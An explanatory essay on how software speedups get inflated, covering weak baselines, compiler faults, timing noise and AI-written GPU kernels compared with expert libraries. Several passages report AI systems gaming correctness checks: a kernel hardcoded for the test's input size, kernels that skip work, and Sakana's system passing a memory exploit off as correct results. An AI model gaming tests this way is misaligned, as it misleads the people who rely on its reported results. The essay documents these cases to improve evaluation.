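In the 2000s, researchers began moving scientific programs from CPUs to GPUs, and many reported speedups of 10x to 1,000x. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) tuned 14 such programs for both kinds of chip and timed them again. On average, an NVIDIA GTX280 graphics card was only 2.5x as fast as an Intel Core i7-960.

| Task | Earlier claim for GPUs | After tuning both sides |
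|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation | 114x | 5x |
| Pricing stock options | 50x | 1.8x |
| Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector | 50x | 1.9x |
| Fast Fourier transform | 40x | 3x |
| Histogram | 40x | 1.8x |

Many of the earlier studies had compared optimized GPU code with unoptimized CPU code. The choice of chips also mattered, since a fast GPU will easily beat a laptop's CPU. The Core i7-960 has four cores, each able to handle four numbers at once. A program that uses one core and handles one number at a time could therefore run 16 times slower than one that uses the whole chip, which would make a GPU's true 2.5x advantage look like 40x.

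Lee and colleagues all worked for Intel, which sold CPUs. The blogger mrb objected that they had compared a recent Intel chip with a two-year-old GPU that was two generations behind. A newer GPU would have widened the gap, though probably not to anywhere near 100x. But they also left out the time needed to copy data to and from the GPU, which favored the GPU. Their results compare different hardware, but a poorly tuned baseline inflates speedups measured on the same hardware in the same way.

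### One setting in PyTorch

KernelBench is a benchmark in which language models try to write faster GPU code for 250 PyTorch programs, of which 100 are single operations, 100 are short sequences of operations and 50 are complete AI models. In May 2026, *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) tested seven language models on it. Each model wrote five independent solutions for each program, with no chance to run or revise them. The researchers timed the solutions on an NVIDIA H200 and kept each model's fastest correct one for each program.

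Under the usual method, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.43x as fast as PyTorch by geometric mean. After two changes to the test, the same kernels scored 0.88x, which is slower than PyTorch. The other six models scored between 0.47x and 0.80x.

One change was to turn on TF32, a PyTorch setting that lets NVIDIA's data-center chips since the A100 multiply matrices of 32-bit numbers up to eight times as fast by rounding the inputs slightly. This takes one line of code, but the usual KernelBench baseline leaves the setting off, so a language model could get a large speedup just by turning it on.

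Zhang and colleagues' other change was to add hidden tests. KernelBench normally checks a kernel on random numbers between 0 and 1. They also tested each kernel with those inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and rejected it if any answer was wrong.

The two changes affected sequences of operations and single operations differently. On sequences, TF32 alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and adding the hidden tests lowered it only slightly, to 0.85x. On single operations, the hidden tests cut it from 1.37x to 1.17x, and adding TF32 lowered it to 0.90x. Most of the sequences spend their time on multiplications that TF32 speeds up. Many single operations involve no such multiplication, but they are simple enough for a model to find a shortcut.

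The results are similar when counted by problem. TF32 cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59 of the 250 problems, and the hidden tests showed that at least one model's kernel was wrong on 35. Only six problems are in both groups.

Kernels with an average speedup of 0.88x can still be useful. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of all problems, and on 63 of the 97 sequences that counted. For the average on those sequences to be 0.85x, the 33 correct but slower kernels must have averaged about 0.62x or worse. An engineer would keep PyTorch's version in those 33 cases, and choosing the faster version for each problem would give an average speedup above 1x.

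The corrected figure may also be too low. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their TF32 change penalizes kernels that leave matrix multiplication to cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that PyTorch uses. They replaced the baseline's timing without regenerating the kernels, so a kernel that called cuBLAS in its default mode was apparently compared with PyTorch in fast mode. A user who turned on TF32 might speed up both. One GPT-5.5 kernel scored 0.21x even though it merged the four steps after a multiplication, which should save some time.

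The researchers largely avoided this problem in another test, which used BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses the chip's fast multiplication units by default. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90x on single operations, 1.63x on sequences and 1.12x on complete models, or about 1.18x across all the problems it solved. It solved fewer problems than before, with correct answers on 82% to 93% at each level, compared with 96% to 99%. GPT-5.5 therefore probably achieved a real gain over a sound baseline, but one smaller than 1.43x.

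Stronger models have appeared since May 2026, and the study did not test agents that run their code, profile it and try again. Zhang and colleagues expect such feedback to improve the results, but they warn that it could also help agents adapt to the tests without fixing the underlying faults. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines this risk by hiding a set of realistic tasks from agents that repeatedly revise their code.

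PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile, which merges operations automatically, was also available as a baseline. Zhang and colleagues say that it would have widened the gap on sequences and complete models, but it isn't always harder to beat than ordinary PyTorch. In an earlier test by the company Sakana AI, the median AI-written kernel for a single operation was 1.13x as fast as ordinary PyTorch but 2.53x as fast as torch.compile. For complete models, the median was 1.29x as fast as ordinary PyTorch and 0.92x as fast as torch.compile. An evaluator should run both baselines and use the faster one for each problem.

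### Wrong answers that pass the tests

The highest speedup in KernelBench-Verified was 374x, for an operation called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. The standard test inputs contain no negative numbers, so the correct output is always the input itself. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the exact dimensions used in the test, and computed ReLU otherwise. Testing on different sizes would therefore not have exposed the shortcut, but reversing the signs of the inputs did.

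A calculation would also have cast doubt on the 374x speedup. The input holds 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, so a real kernel has to read 6.4 gigabytes and write another 6.4. The H200 moves at most 4.8 terabytes a second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For the speedup to be real, PyTorch would have had to take about a second for the same simple operation. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers, recommends this kind of check for every kernel.

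Some problems require no computation. Three of the KernelBench sequences produce zeros whatever the input, and GPT-5.5 achieved speedups of 34x, 71x and 235x on them by simply returning zeros. Those answers are correct, so no hidden test could reject them, and Zhang and colleagues excluded the problems instead. Including them would have raised GPT-5.5's corrected average on sequences from 0.85x to about 0.98x.

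Hidden tests can also miss errors. The researchers asked two language models to review the 453 kernels that had passed every test and beaten PyTorch. Both flagged the same six kernels, and a manual check confirmed four as exploits. One of these, written by Kimi K2.6, multiplied a table of predictions by the wrong targets and scored 8.3x. The tests missed the error because the task was to average about a billion results, and on random data the wrong average is almost identical to the right one. One reviewer also flagged eight kernels with incorrect algebra, so more than four kernels were faulty.

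Another confirmed case concerned running products, in which each output is the product of all the inputs so far. GPT-5.5's kernel first filled the output with zeros, then stopped multiplying as soon as the product reached zero. This gives the right answer for all ordinary numbers. But the test inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the product becomes too small to represent and rounds to zero after about 150 of the 32,768 multiplications in each row. The 4.3x speedup came from skipping the rest and would disappear on data whose products don't reach zero. The hidden tests altered the inputs but checked only the answers, not the speed.

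The best-known case of such errors is Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, a system named after the language programmers use to write kernels for NVIDIA chips. In February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system had sped up 186 of the 250 KernelBench problems by a median of 1.52x, and some operations by 50x or more. The company advertised speedups of 10x to 100x. Outside users soon examined the kernels, and one found that the system had exploited the checking code (Import AI newsletter, 2025).

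Sakana AI acknowledged within days that its system had found a "memory exploit" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes one such exploit, in which the kernel does nothing and the checking code reads its "result" from memory that still holds the reference program's correct answer.

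The company later published a revised system and a stricter benchmark. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new system got an average speedup of 3.13x on the 200 simpler KernelBench problems. Removing the problems with exploitable flaws lowered the average to 1.49x. Some of the fake speedups were as high as 120x. Zhang and colleagues note that this work did not correct the TF32 setting, so even 1.49x may be too high.

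The revised study also found that some kernels were fast only at the input size the system had tuned them for. The kernels for layer normalization and a small neural-network layer lost speed at other sizes, while one for part of an image classifier kept its advantage. Zhang and colleagues consider tuning for a fixed size legitimate, because fast GPU code depends on knowing the dimensions in advance. A company that always runs the same sizes gets the full benefit, but a general library does not. A reported speedup should therefore come with the sizes it covers.

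Later researchers have had to clean up Sakana AI's published kernels before using them for comparison. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a review covering 59 problems. For each problem, reviewers started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel in an archive of about 30,000. If it cheated or merely called PyTorch, they moved on to the next fastest until one passed or none remained.

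### A compiler bug behind a faster Python

Careful people can mismeasure a speedup even when the programs are correct. CPython, the standard version of Python, turns a program into simple instructions and runs them one at a time. After each instruction, it jumps to the code for the next. In early 2025, its developers added a design that puts the code for each instruction in its own function, which ends by calling the function for the next instruction (a tail call). They reported that Python ran 9–15% faster on average.

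The engineer Nelson Elhage couldn't see why the change should help so much and spent several weeks building and timing dozens of versions. His *Performance of the Python 3.14 tail-call interpreter* traces most of the gain to a fault in version 19 of the Clang compiler. The old interpreter was supposed to give each instruction its own jump to the next, and Clang 18 produced 332 such jumps. Clang 19 merged them into three, which made the old interpreter take 9% longer on an Intel machine and 12% longer on an Apple one.

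The table gives the new interpreter's speedup over the old one, calculated from Elhage's results, for each compiler that built the old one.

| Compiler for the old interpreter | Intel machine | Apple machine |
|---|---|---|
| Clang 19, with the fault | 1.12x | 1.12x |
| Clang 19, with settings that avoid the fault | 1.02x | 1.02x |
| Clang 18 | 1.03x | 1.00x |
| GCC 14 | 1.01x | not tested |

The developers had built both versions with the same compiler, which is normally the right way to isolate a change. They couldn't have used Clang 18, because the new version needs features that first appeared in Clang 19. Their timings were accurate, and anyone whose old Python was built with Clang 19 would have gained about 10% by switching. But most of that gain came from undoing a slowdown that nobody had noticed for five months.

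Ken Jin, who had added the new design, apologized in *I'm Sorry for Python's tail-calling Interpreter's Results* (2025) and revised the gain to 3–5%. Python's release notes also include a warning about the inflated figure, according to a comment in the discussion *News faster CPython, JIT and 3.14*.

Jin later reported in *Python 3.15’s interpreter for Windows x86-64 should hopefully be 15% faster* (2025) that the design gave speedups of about 5% on Apple computers with a corrected compiler and about 15% on Windows with Microsoft's compiler. Jin suspects that compilers skip useful optimizations in the old design because it puts 12,000 lines in a single function.

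This time, Jin also tested older compilers. In a test on Windows, the new interpreter was 1.42x as fast as the old one built with the same 2026 compiler, and 1.37x as fast as the old one built with the 2022 version, which did best among the earlier compilers. A fault new to the 2026 compiler could therefore explain only a little of the gain. The test was a single run of a toy benchmark, so it is better evidence about the baseline than about the size of the speedup.

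Elhage, who works at the AI company Anthropic, adds that when colleagues read about a new machine-learning method, they often first ask what baseline its inventors compared it with. In Elhage's experience, poorly tuned baselines explain "a surprising fraction of supposed improvements".

### Timing noise and memory layout

The same program rarely takes the same time twice. Other programs use the processor at the same time, and chips change their clock speed as they heat up. This noise can be large enough to look like a useful optimization. Shypula and colleagues, for example, measured a 1.12x speedup between identical programs.

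Repeating the test reduces random noise. If the errors in separate runs are independent, averaging n runs divides the noise by √n, so 2% noise falls to about 0.6% over ten runs. Zhang and colleagues ran each kernel three times to warm up the chip, then averaged ten timed runs.

Very short GPU tasks create another problem because the time needed to launch a kernel can dominate the measurement. The Stanford lab found dozens of KernelBench problems that finished in microseconds, short enough for this to happen. Suppose each launch takes 10 microseconds. Halving a kernel's work from 4 microseconds to 2 then makes it appear only 1.17x as fast. A kernel that replaces five separate launches with one could appear nearly 5x as fast, even if it would gain little on inputs large enough to keep the chip busy. The lab enlarged the inputs so that most tasks take between 1 and 15 milliseconds, which made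 the ReLU task run about 530 times as long.

A GPU also works independently of the CPU that sends it commands. If the timer stops when the CPU has sent its last command, the measurement leaves out work the GPU is still doing. The lab lists kernels that exploit this by running their calculations in one queue while the benchmark times another.

Repeating a measurement doesn't remove an error that is the same in every run. A CPU program's speed depends partly on where its code and data sit in memory, since this affects how well they fit in the cache and how accurately the processor predicts branches. *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz et al., 2009) studied two details that should make no difference to speed. One was the order in which the build tools join the parts of a program. The other was the total size of the environment variables, which are short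 settings, such as the user's name, that the operating system stores near the program's data.

"Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!" showed that either the total size of the environment variables or the order in which a program's files are linked could decide whether a compiler's highest optimization level seemed to make the program faster or slower. The effect appeared on every processor tested, with both compilers, and in most of the C programs from SPEC's 2006 collection. The paper also surveyed 133 recent research papers and found none that dealt with the problem adequately. A researcher might therefore time a program a hundred times, get nearly the same result each time, and still report a speedup that depends on the length of a user name, which is stored in an environment variable.

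Curtsinger and Berger built a tool called Stabilizer (2013) to remove the error that memory layout introduces into timings. It repeatedly moves a program's code and data to random places in memory while the program runs, so each timing averages over many layouts. They found that changing only the order of a program's parts could reduce its performance by up to 57%. With random layouts, LLVM's second optimization level was clearly better than its first, but they could not distinguish the third level's gain over the second from noise.

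Any patch that adds or removes code can shift the code after it, so a patch may gain a few percent from a lucky code layout and lose it with the next edit. Many compiler releases improve the typical program by only about 1% a year, which is well within the range that layout can produce. These two studies tested CPU programs, so their figures may not apply to GPU kernels.

### Picking the fastest of many candidates

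Noise becomes a bigger problem when someone tries many versions and reports the fastest. Suppose an AI system writes 100 kernels that are all as fast as the original, and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%. Some kernels will appear faster by luck, and the one with the luckiest timing will be reported as the fastest.

If 100 candidate kernels are all exactly as fast as the original, and their timing errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2%, the lowest measured time will on average be 2.51 standard deviations, or 5.0%, below the true time. The best candidate then appears to be a 1.05x speedup, although nothing has improved. This false gain grows slowly with the number of candidates.

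| Equally fast candidates | Luckiest result, in standard deviations | Apparent time saved with 2% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.7% |

Averaging ten runs of every candidate would cut the false gain from picking the fastest of 100 candidates from 5.0% to about 1.6%, if the errors are independent between runs. An error from memory layout is the same in all ten runs of a candidate, so selection would still favor the candidate with the layout that happened to run fastest.

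Real candidates differ in speed, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If the kernels' true times also vary with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of 100 will appear to take about 7.1% less time than the average kernel, and about half of that difference will be real.

A team can correct this error by timing the winner again, together with the baseline, and reporting only the new result. The luck that made the kernel win does not carry over to a new timing, so on average the new result will be neither too high nor too low. This works only if the team does not select again. If it retests its ten best kernels and reports the fastest, part of the error returns. For CPU programs, the team should also rebuild both versions with several memory layouts.

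Choosing the fastest of many candidates is a legitimate way to find fast code, and *CudaForge* (2025), for example, reports the best correct kernel its system generated for each task. But the fastest measurement can owe part of its lead to timing noise, which matters most when gains are small and when a score counts any speedup above 1x as a success. If 100 kernels are exactly as fast as PyTorch and researchers time each kernel and PyTorch once, the chance that at least one kernel appears faster than PyTorch is 100 in 101. Ouyang and colleagues counted any speedup above 1x as a success when they gave the model DeepSeek-V3 100 attempts at each sequence of operations. It beat PyTorch on 37% of the sequences, compared with 4% for a single attempt. Most of that rise is probably real, since extra attempts also produce more correct kernels, but the score alone can't show how much.

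Counting only some of the problems can also inflate a measured speedup. The 1.52x median for the AI CUDA Engineer covered only the 186 problems on which it matched or beat PyTorch, and the median for all 250 was 1.34x. A stricter correctness test can also raise the score by excluding slow kernels. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only a tenth as much numerical error, GPT-5.5's score on single operations rose from 0.90x to 1.25x, although its kernels were no faster. The share of problems with a correct answer fell from 99% to 83%, and GPT-5.5 had been slower than PyTorch on most of the problems that dropped out. To prevent such a rise, an evaluator can count every problem and score it as 1x whenever the kernel is wrong or slower than PyTorch, assuming that users would then keep the original code.

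### Checks for each error

An evaluator can't detect most of these errors from the reported speedup alone, and also needs the code, the baseline's settings and the number of attempts. The table gives an example of each error and the check that would catch it.

| Error | Case | Reported | Corrected | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | fluid simulation on GPUs | 114x | 5x | tune both sides equally |
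| Standard setting turned off | GPT-5.5 on sequences of operations | 1.67x | 0.88x, possibly too low | turn the setting on for both sides |
| Wrong answers accepted | Sakana AI's revised system | 3.13x | 1.49x | use hidden inputs with other signs and sizes, and read the fastest code |
| Skipped work | ReLU | 374x | no valid result | compare the time with the hardware limit |
| Task with a constant answer | three KernelBench sequences | 34x to 235x | no valid result | confirm that the output changes with the input |
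| Speed that depends on the test data | running products | 4.3x | not measured | time the code on several kinds of input |
| Fault in the baseline's compiler | CPython | 1.12x | 1.00x to 1.03x | build the old version with several compilers |
| Lucky memory layout | highest compiler optimization level | a gain or a loss | no clear difference | randomize the layout |
| Lucky timing | best of 100 equal candidates | 1.05x | 1.00x | time the winner afresh |
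| Failures left out | AI CUDA Engineer | 1.52x | 1.34x, before removing invalid kernels | count every problem |

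## What have AI systems gained over expert-written GPU code?

Most speedups on KernelBench are relative to PyTorch, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Beating kernels that specialists have already tuned is harder, but several AI systems did so in 2026. They typically gained about 10% or less on the kernels that experts had worked on hardest, and as much as 30x on newer operations with slow baselines.

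A system's measured speedup can depend heavily on the baseline. Gai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing CUDA like a Human*, describe KernelPro, an Amazon system that writes kernels, profiles them and tries again. Its average speedups on the three levels of KernelBench were 2.42x, 4.69x and 5.30x. On an NVIDIA Hopper chip, its speedup was only 1.23x over mixture-of-experts training kernels that engineers had tuned by hand. The engineers had used Triton, a higher-level GPU language than the CUDA that KernelPro wrote, so part of the 1.23x may come from the change of language.

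Many other headline figures are also gains over PyTorch. In *AdaExplore*, Du, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) used the small model GPT-5-mini and an NVIDIA A6000, and report speedups over standard PyTorch of 3.11x on short sequences of operations and 1.62x on complete models. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) made language models several times as fast as in standard PyTorch. Their system's kernels were competitive with FlashAttention in some settings and slower in others. They did better against the hand-optimized kernels for Mamba, a type of language model that doesn't use attention, approaching or beating them in several settings.

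### Attention kernels, from AlphaEvolve to AVO

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It keeps a pool of programs, has a language model rewrite the promising ones, tests the results and repeats. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster. Gai and colleagues say the method needs millions of samples over days of computing. Experts had already achieved a larger speedup on attention with FlashAttention-2.

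In AlphaEvolve, fixed rules decide which programs to change and when to test them, and the language model only writes the candidates. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe an NVIDIA system that leaves all of these decisions to a coding agent. They compared it with three systems closer to AlphaEvolve's design, including OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Each system had about 11 hours per task on one H100. On three attention tasks, AVO beat the best of the other systems by 22% to 39%.

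AVO's main test compared its attention kernel on the B200 with FlashAttention-4 and NVIDIA's cuDNN library. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked for seven days without human help, explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. On causal attention, its final kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. Without causal masking, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long texts and not measurably faster on shorter ones.

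The most effective change that Chen and colleagues examined closely was to the softmax computation. The kernel processes scores in tiles and keeps track of the largest score so far. When a tile contains a larger one, the kernel has to rescale its partial result. An earlier version of AVO's kernel checked whether rescaling was necessary, but the check made groups of threads wait for one another. The agent removed the check and made the kernel multiply every time, using a factor of 1 when the largest score had not changed. The extra multiplications took less time than the waiting, and the kernel became 8.1% faster without causal masking and 1.6% faster with it.

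The agent had tuned the kernel on only four text lengths, so Chen and colleagues later tested it on 80 combinations of text length, batch size and masking. The kernel was 3.0% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average and 10.0% faster than cuDNN. The gain over FlashAttention-4 is smaller than the 7.3% that TLX Attention achieved on different cases. Both gains are normal for a kernel that already runs at around 70% of the chip's peak rate.

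Neither cuDNN nor FlashAttention-4 was always the stronger baseline. cuDNN was harder to beat in the original causal tests, but FlashAttention-4 was harder across the 80 combinations. A new kernel should therefore have to beat whichever library is faster on each input.

### A 1.46x gain that shrinks to 1.07x

Oliaro and colleagues made this stricter comparison for KernelSeek, a system in which a person steers a coding agent, often by asking short questions. Between June and August 2026, the system produced one attention kernel for the H200 and another for the B200. The agent could not use NVIDIA's kernel libraries, so it had to write much of the code that other developers get from them. The table gives KernelSeek's average speedup against increasingly strong baselines.

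| Baseline for each test case | H200, 182 cases | B200, 124 cases |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 (H200) or FlashAttention-4 (B200) | 1.16x | 1.46x |
| the faster of FlashAttention and FlashInfer | 1.16x | 1.39x |
| the fastest of FlashAttention, FlashInfer and cuDNN | 1.10x | 1.07x |

On the B200, KernelSeek's kernel at least matched the fastest alternative in only 63 of the 124 cases. It did best on a group of very short tasks, where it averaged a 1.42x speedup. Part of that gain arose because FlashAttention-4 launches each task slowly, not because it calculates slowly. The kernel ran at 0.92x the speed of the best alternative on the kinds of input that attention papers usually test, and at 1.02x on eight cases from production models.

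The 1.46x figure is therefore accurate, but it mostly reflects inputs on which FlashAttention-4 is slow. The speedup is still useful to someone who runs those inputs and has no better library, but it is weak evidence that the system can write faster code than the specialists for the cases they cared about most.

### Cursor's kernels and the hardware limit

SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark that estimates a floor on each task's running time, has 235 problems from 124 AI models. A kernel scores 0.5 for matching a set baseline and 1 for reaching the hardware limit. Lin and colleagues ran their own optimizing agent on all the problems, and its median score was 0.732. They also flagged 14.5% of its submissions as attempts to game the test.

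The coding company Cursor worked with NVIDIA to run a team of agents on the same problems in 2026. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, reports that the agents worked for three weeks on 27 B200 chips without human intervention. The 38% is a gain over PyTorch code that another AI agent had optimized, so it doesn't measure improvement over human experts' code. The median score of 0.56 can't safely be compared with the 0.732 from NVIDIA's agent, because the two tests appear to use different baselines for a score of 0.5.

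Two of the problems did have an expert baseline. One was grouped-query attention during prompt processing. In this type of attention, several attention heads share the same stored data. Cursor's kernel scored 0.97, close to the hardware limit, and was 1.84x as fast as the one in FlashInfer, a library of expert-written kernels for running language models. FlashInfer's kernel must therefore have been running at no more than 54% of the limit on those inputs, which left far more room for improvement than the attention kernels that AVO tried to beat.

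The other problem was matrix multiplication, with NVIDIA's heavily tuned cuBLAS library as the baseline. Cursor's kernel reached only 86% of cuBLAS's speed overall, although it was up to 9% faster on the small matrices that matter when a model generates text. The agents had tuned their kernel for the exact sizes in the test, while cuBLAS has to handle any size.

These expert kernels have much less room for speedup than PyTorch code. *SOLAR* (2026) estimates how far SOL-ExecBench's workloads start from the hardware limit. The average gap ranges from 10.2x for sequences of operations to 35.8x for operations in low-precision number formats, whereas an attention kernel at 75% of the limit can be sped up by at most 1.33x.

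### Eight hand-tuned TPU kernels

Google's AI chips, called TPUs, have their own compiler, XLA, and their own language for writing kernels by hand. Far less public code exists for them than for NVIDIA's chips, so language models have had fewer examples to learn from. Tschand, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 50 TPU tasks in *JAXBench*, eight of which include an expert-written kernel. They improved the expert kernels by trying 203 combinations of block sizes.

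In July 2026, they reported that an agent using Gemini 3 Flash made those eight operations run 1.60x as fast as XLA did, while the expert kernels ran 2.08x as fast. The agent's code ran at about 77% of the experts' speed. Two months later, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reported in *MaxKernel* that a Google system using the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro had overtaken the experts, with a speedup of 2.32x against their 2.02x.

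Both figures use XLA as the baseline, so dividing one by the other gives a gain over expert code of only 1.15x. The paper's detailed results give slightly different averages, 2.69x and 2.43x, which make the gain 1.11x. The table divides the speed of MaxKernel's code by that of the expert code for each operation.

| Operation | Experts, over XLA | MaxKernel, over XLA | MaxKernel, over experts |
|---|---|---|---|
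| Paged attention | 2.41x | 6.74x | 2.80x |
| Sparse attention | 2.45x | 5.03x | 2.05x |
| Grouped matrix multiplication | 1.69x | 2.39x | 1.41x |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40x | 2.51x | 1.05x |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03x | 1.03x | 1.00x |
| FlashAttention | 2.47x | 2.37x | 0.96x |
| Latent attention | 4.26x | 3.87x | 0.91x |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65x | 1.42x | 0.31x |

MaxKernel roughly matched the experts on a typical kernel, with a median speedup of about 1.02x. Its average lead depends on large speedups in paged and sparse attention, which outweigh a large slowdown in ragged paged attention (where texts of different lengths share a batch). Choosing the faster kernel for each operation would be 1.31x as fast on average as using only the expert code. Neither MaxKernel nor the experts could do much to speed up plain matrix multiplication, where XLA's code already used about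 79% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

MaxKernel got these results by running five independent attempts and keeping the fastest correct kernel. An alternative search, which repeatedly dropped slower candidates, averaged a 1.73x speedup over XLA and produced slower kernels than the experts did. Wang and colleagues kept hand-tuned kernels out of the system's reference material so it could not look them up, though public ones may have been in the model's training data. They also accepted larger numerical errors than JAXBench does on three of the eight operations, but none of these was among the three that MaxKernel won by the widest margins.

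The expert baseline is less certain for ragged paged attention. Tschand and colleagues report that the hand-written kernel is up to 16.3x as fast as XLA, compared with 4.65x in MaxKernel's results. If the higher figure applies to the same inputs, MaxKernel was even further behind the expert code.

### The FlashInfer contest

The largest reported gains over a named expert library come from a contest at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems. The contest used *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that takes its tasks from real language-model services, and ran the entries on B200 chips. Teams could guide their agents or submit a fully automatic system.

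*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry from the Chinese company Baidu. Codex and Claude Code wrote the kernels, while people chose reference code, designed the tests, and redirected the agents when progress stopped. The team also ran a fully automatic system on the same five tasks. Two tasks involve sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some earlier tokens. Two more involve Gated DeltaNet, which replaces attention with a running summary that the model updates at each token.

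| Task | With expert guidance | Fully automatic | Highest speed the baseline can have had, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68x | 14.54x | 3% |
| Selecting tokens for sparse attention | 18.05x | 3.81x | 6% |
| Gated DeltaNet, reading the prompt | 13.70x | 1.03x | 7% |
| Mixture-of-experts layer | 1.62x | 0.27x | 62% |
| Gated DeltaNet, generating text | 1.12x | 0.83x | 89% |

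The last column follows from the speedups. If a new program runs the same task 29.68x as fast, the old one ran at no more than 1/29.68, or about 3%, of the fastest possible speed. Tuned attention kernels reach 70% to 80% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate. The baselines for the top three tasks therefore can't have been well tuned for this chip and these inputs, even though they came from an expert library. The team measured the contest speedups itself under contest-like conditions, and they are not official scores.

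A rival entry provides more evidence that one of those baselines was weak. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, optimized the two Gated DeltaNet tasks with AI help and finished outside the top three. For reading prompts, their kernel processed tokens one at a time and took 239 microseconds on average. The leading teams' kernels grouped tokens into chunks, which let them use the chip's fast matrix units, and took about 50 to 60 microseconds. Even the slower kernel would be about three times as fast as the 712-microsecond baseline that Shui and colleagues measured.

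For text generation, however, the same team's kernel took 9.3 microseconds, while the baseline in the Baidu tests took 6.9. During development, Shin and colleagues had thought they were well ahead because their kernel was 1.98x as fast as FlashInfer on rented cloud chips. In an official run on a B200, it was 0.80x as fast. The kernel ran faster in the official test, but FlashInfer's time fell much further, from 29.3 microseconds to 6.55.

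Their official score for the track, 1.58x, averages the two tasks, so a large gain over a slow baseline on one can hide a loss to a fast baseline on the other. Shin and colleagues add that, according to the contest's FAQ, this track's scores compare entries with a simple reference program, not with optimized FlashInfer code.

The mixture-of-experts result is more convincing because several teams reached nearly the same figure. Shui and colleagues got a 1.62x speedup. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports an official score of 1.71x, just above the 1.68x of the best entry in the guided track. AVO got 1.60x in 24 hours on one B200, against the FlashInfer-Bench reference. The tests averaged their results in different ways, but together they suggest that this kernel could be sped up by at least 1.6x and that no one had found a much larger speedup.

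Kernels in production software can also be poorly tuned. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on kernels from 11 models, measuring speedups against the kernels in those models' production software. The agents achieved speedups of 1.6x to 6.6x on individual kernels. The models came from eight fields, including robotics and recommendation, and experts have probably spent much less time on many of these operations than on attention. But only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly inside the full models without changes, so many of the speedups were not yet usable.

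### Does expert guidance help?

In the Baidu tests, the guided kernels were 1.35x to 13.25x as fast as the automatic ones, two of which were slower than the baseline. Shui and colleagues conclude that expert directions, good reference code and knowledge of the workload remain critical. However, AVO achieved a 1.60x speedup on the mixture-of-experts layer without human guidance, nearly equaling the guided result. The automatic entry's low scores may therefore reflect that particular system more than automatic systems in general.

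The KernelSeek team ran a closer comparison. They first built an automatic agent with a profiler that explained its results, a library of documentation and a memory of past lessons. It used Claude Opus 4.8 for about 62 hours, at a cost of $660, to write an attention kernel for the H200. Its best version ran at half the speed of FlashAttention-3. In the same week, on the same 26 test cases, KernelSeek reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 after 41 hours of active work and 40 messages from a person.

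The automatic agent stopped improving after 35 of its 133 steps. It kept making small edits to one design, and its memory recorded a supposed hardware limit that FlashAttention-3 does not run into. Each new session accepted this conclusion without the reasoning behind it. KernelSeek's agent also settled on wrong explanations, but a person challenged them. When the person asked which cases were pulling the average down, the agent found that three sizes were running on slow backup code at about 0.01x. Fixing them raised the average from 0.44x to 0.96x in four hours.

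The comparison does not cleanly test the effect of guidance, because Oliaro and colleagues ran each system only once and used different software to run the agents, and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a related set of cases. The person who steered KernelSeek wrote no code but was experienced enough to know which measurement to ask for.

Evidence from AVO also suggests that redirecting a stuck agent helps more than giving it information. AVO's automatic supervisor reviews the agent's progress when it stalls and suggests new directions. When Chen and colleagues removed the supervisor, the resulting kernels took 88% longer to run on one task and 48% longer on another. When they removed the documentation and reference code, the kernels took only 2% and 14% longer.

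Too much expert advice may even be harmful. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) describes experiments by the company Together in which agents given a store of expert knowledge achieved 25% to 31% less speedup in the same working time. Agents also did worse when they started with expert-written strategies than when they were given a one-line request to make the model fast. These results contradict Shui and colleagues' emphasis on reference material, though the tasks and agents differed. Barber remarks that the failed aids looked like the recommended practice of six months earlier, so the best form of help may change with each generation of models.

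### What the kernels cost

FlashAttention-4 and the version of cuDNN for the same chips each took months of manual work, according to Chen and colleagues, while AVO's search took a week. But the agent could read FlashAttention-4's source code, so it started with the product of that manual work. A fair comparison of effort would give an expert the same code and a week to improve it, and none of these tests did that.

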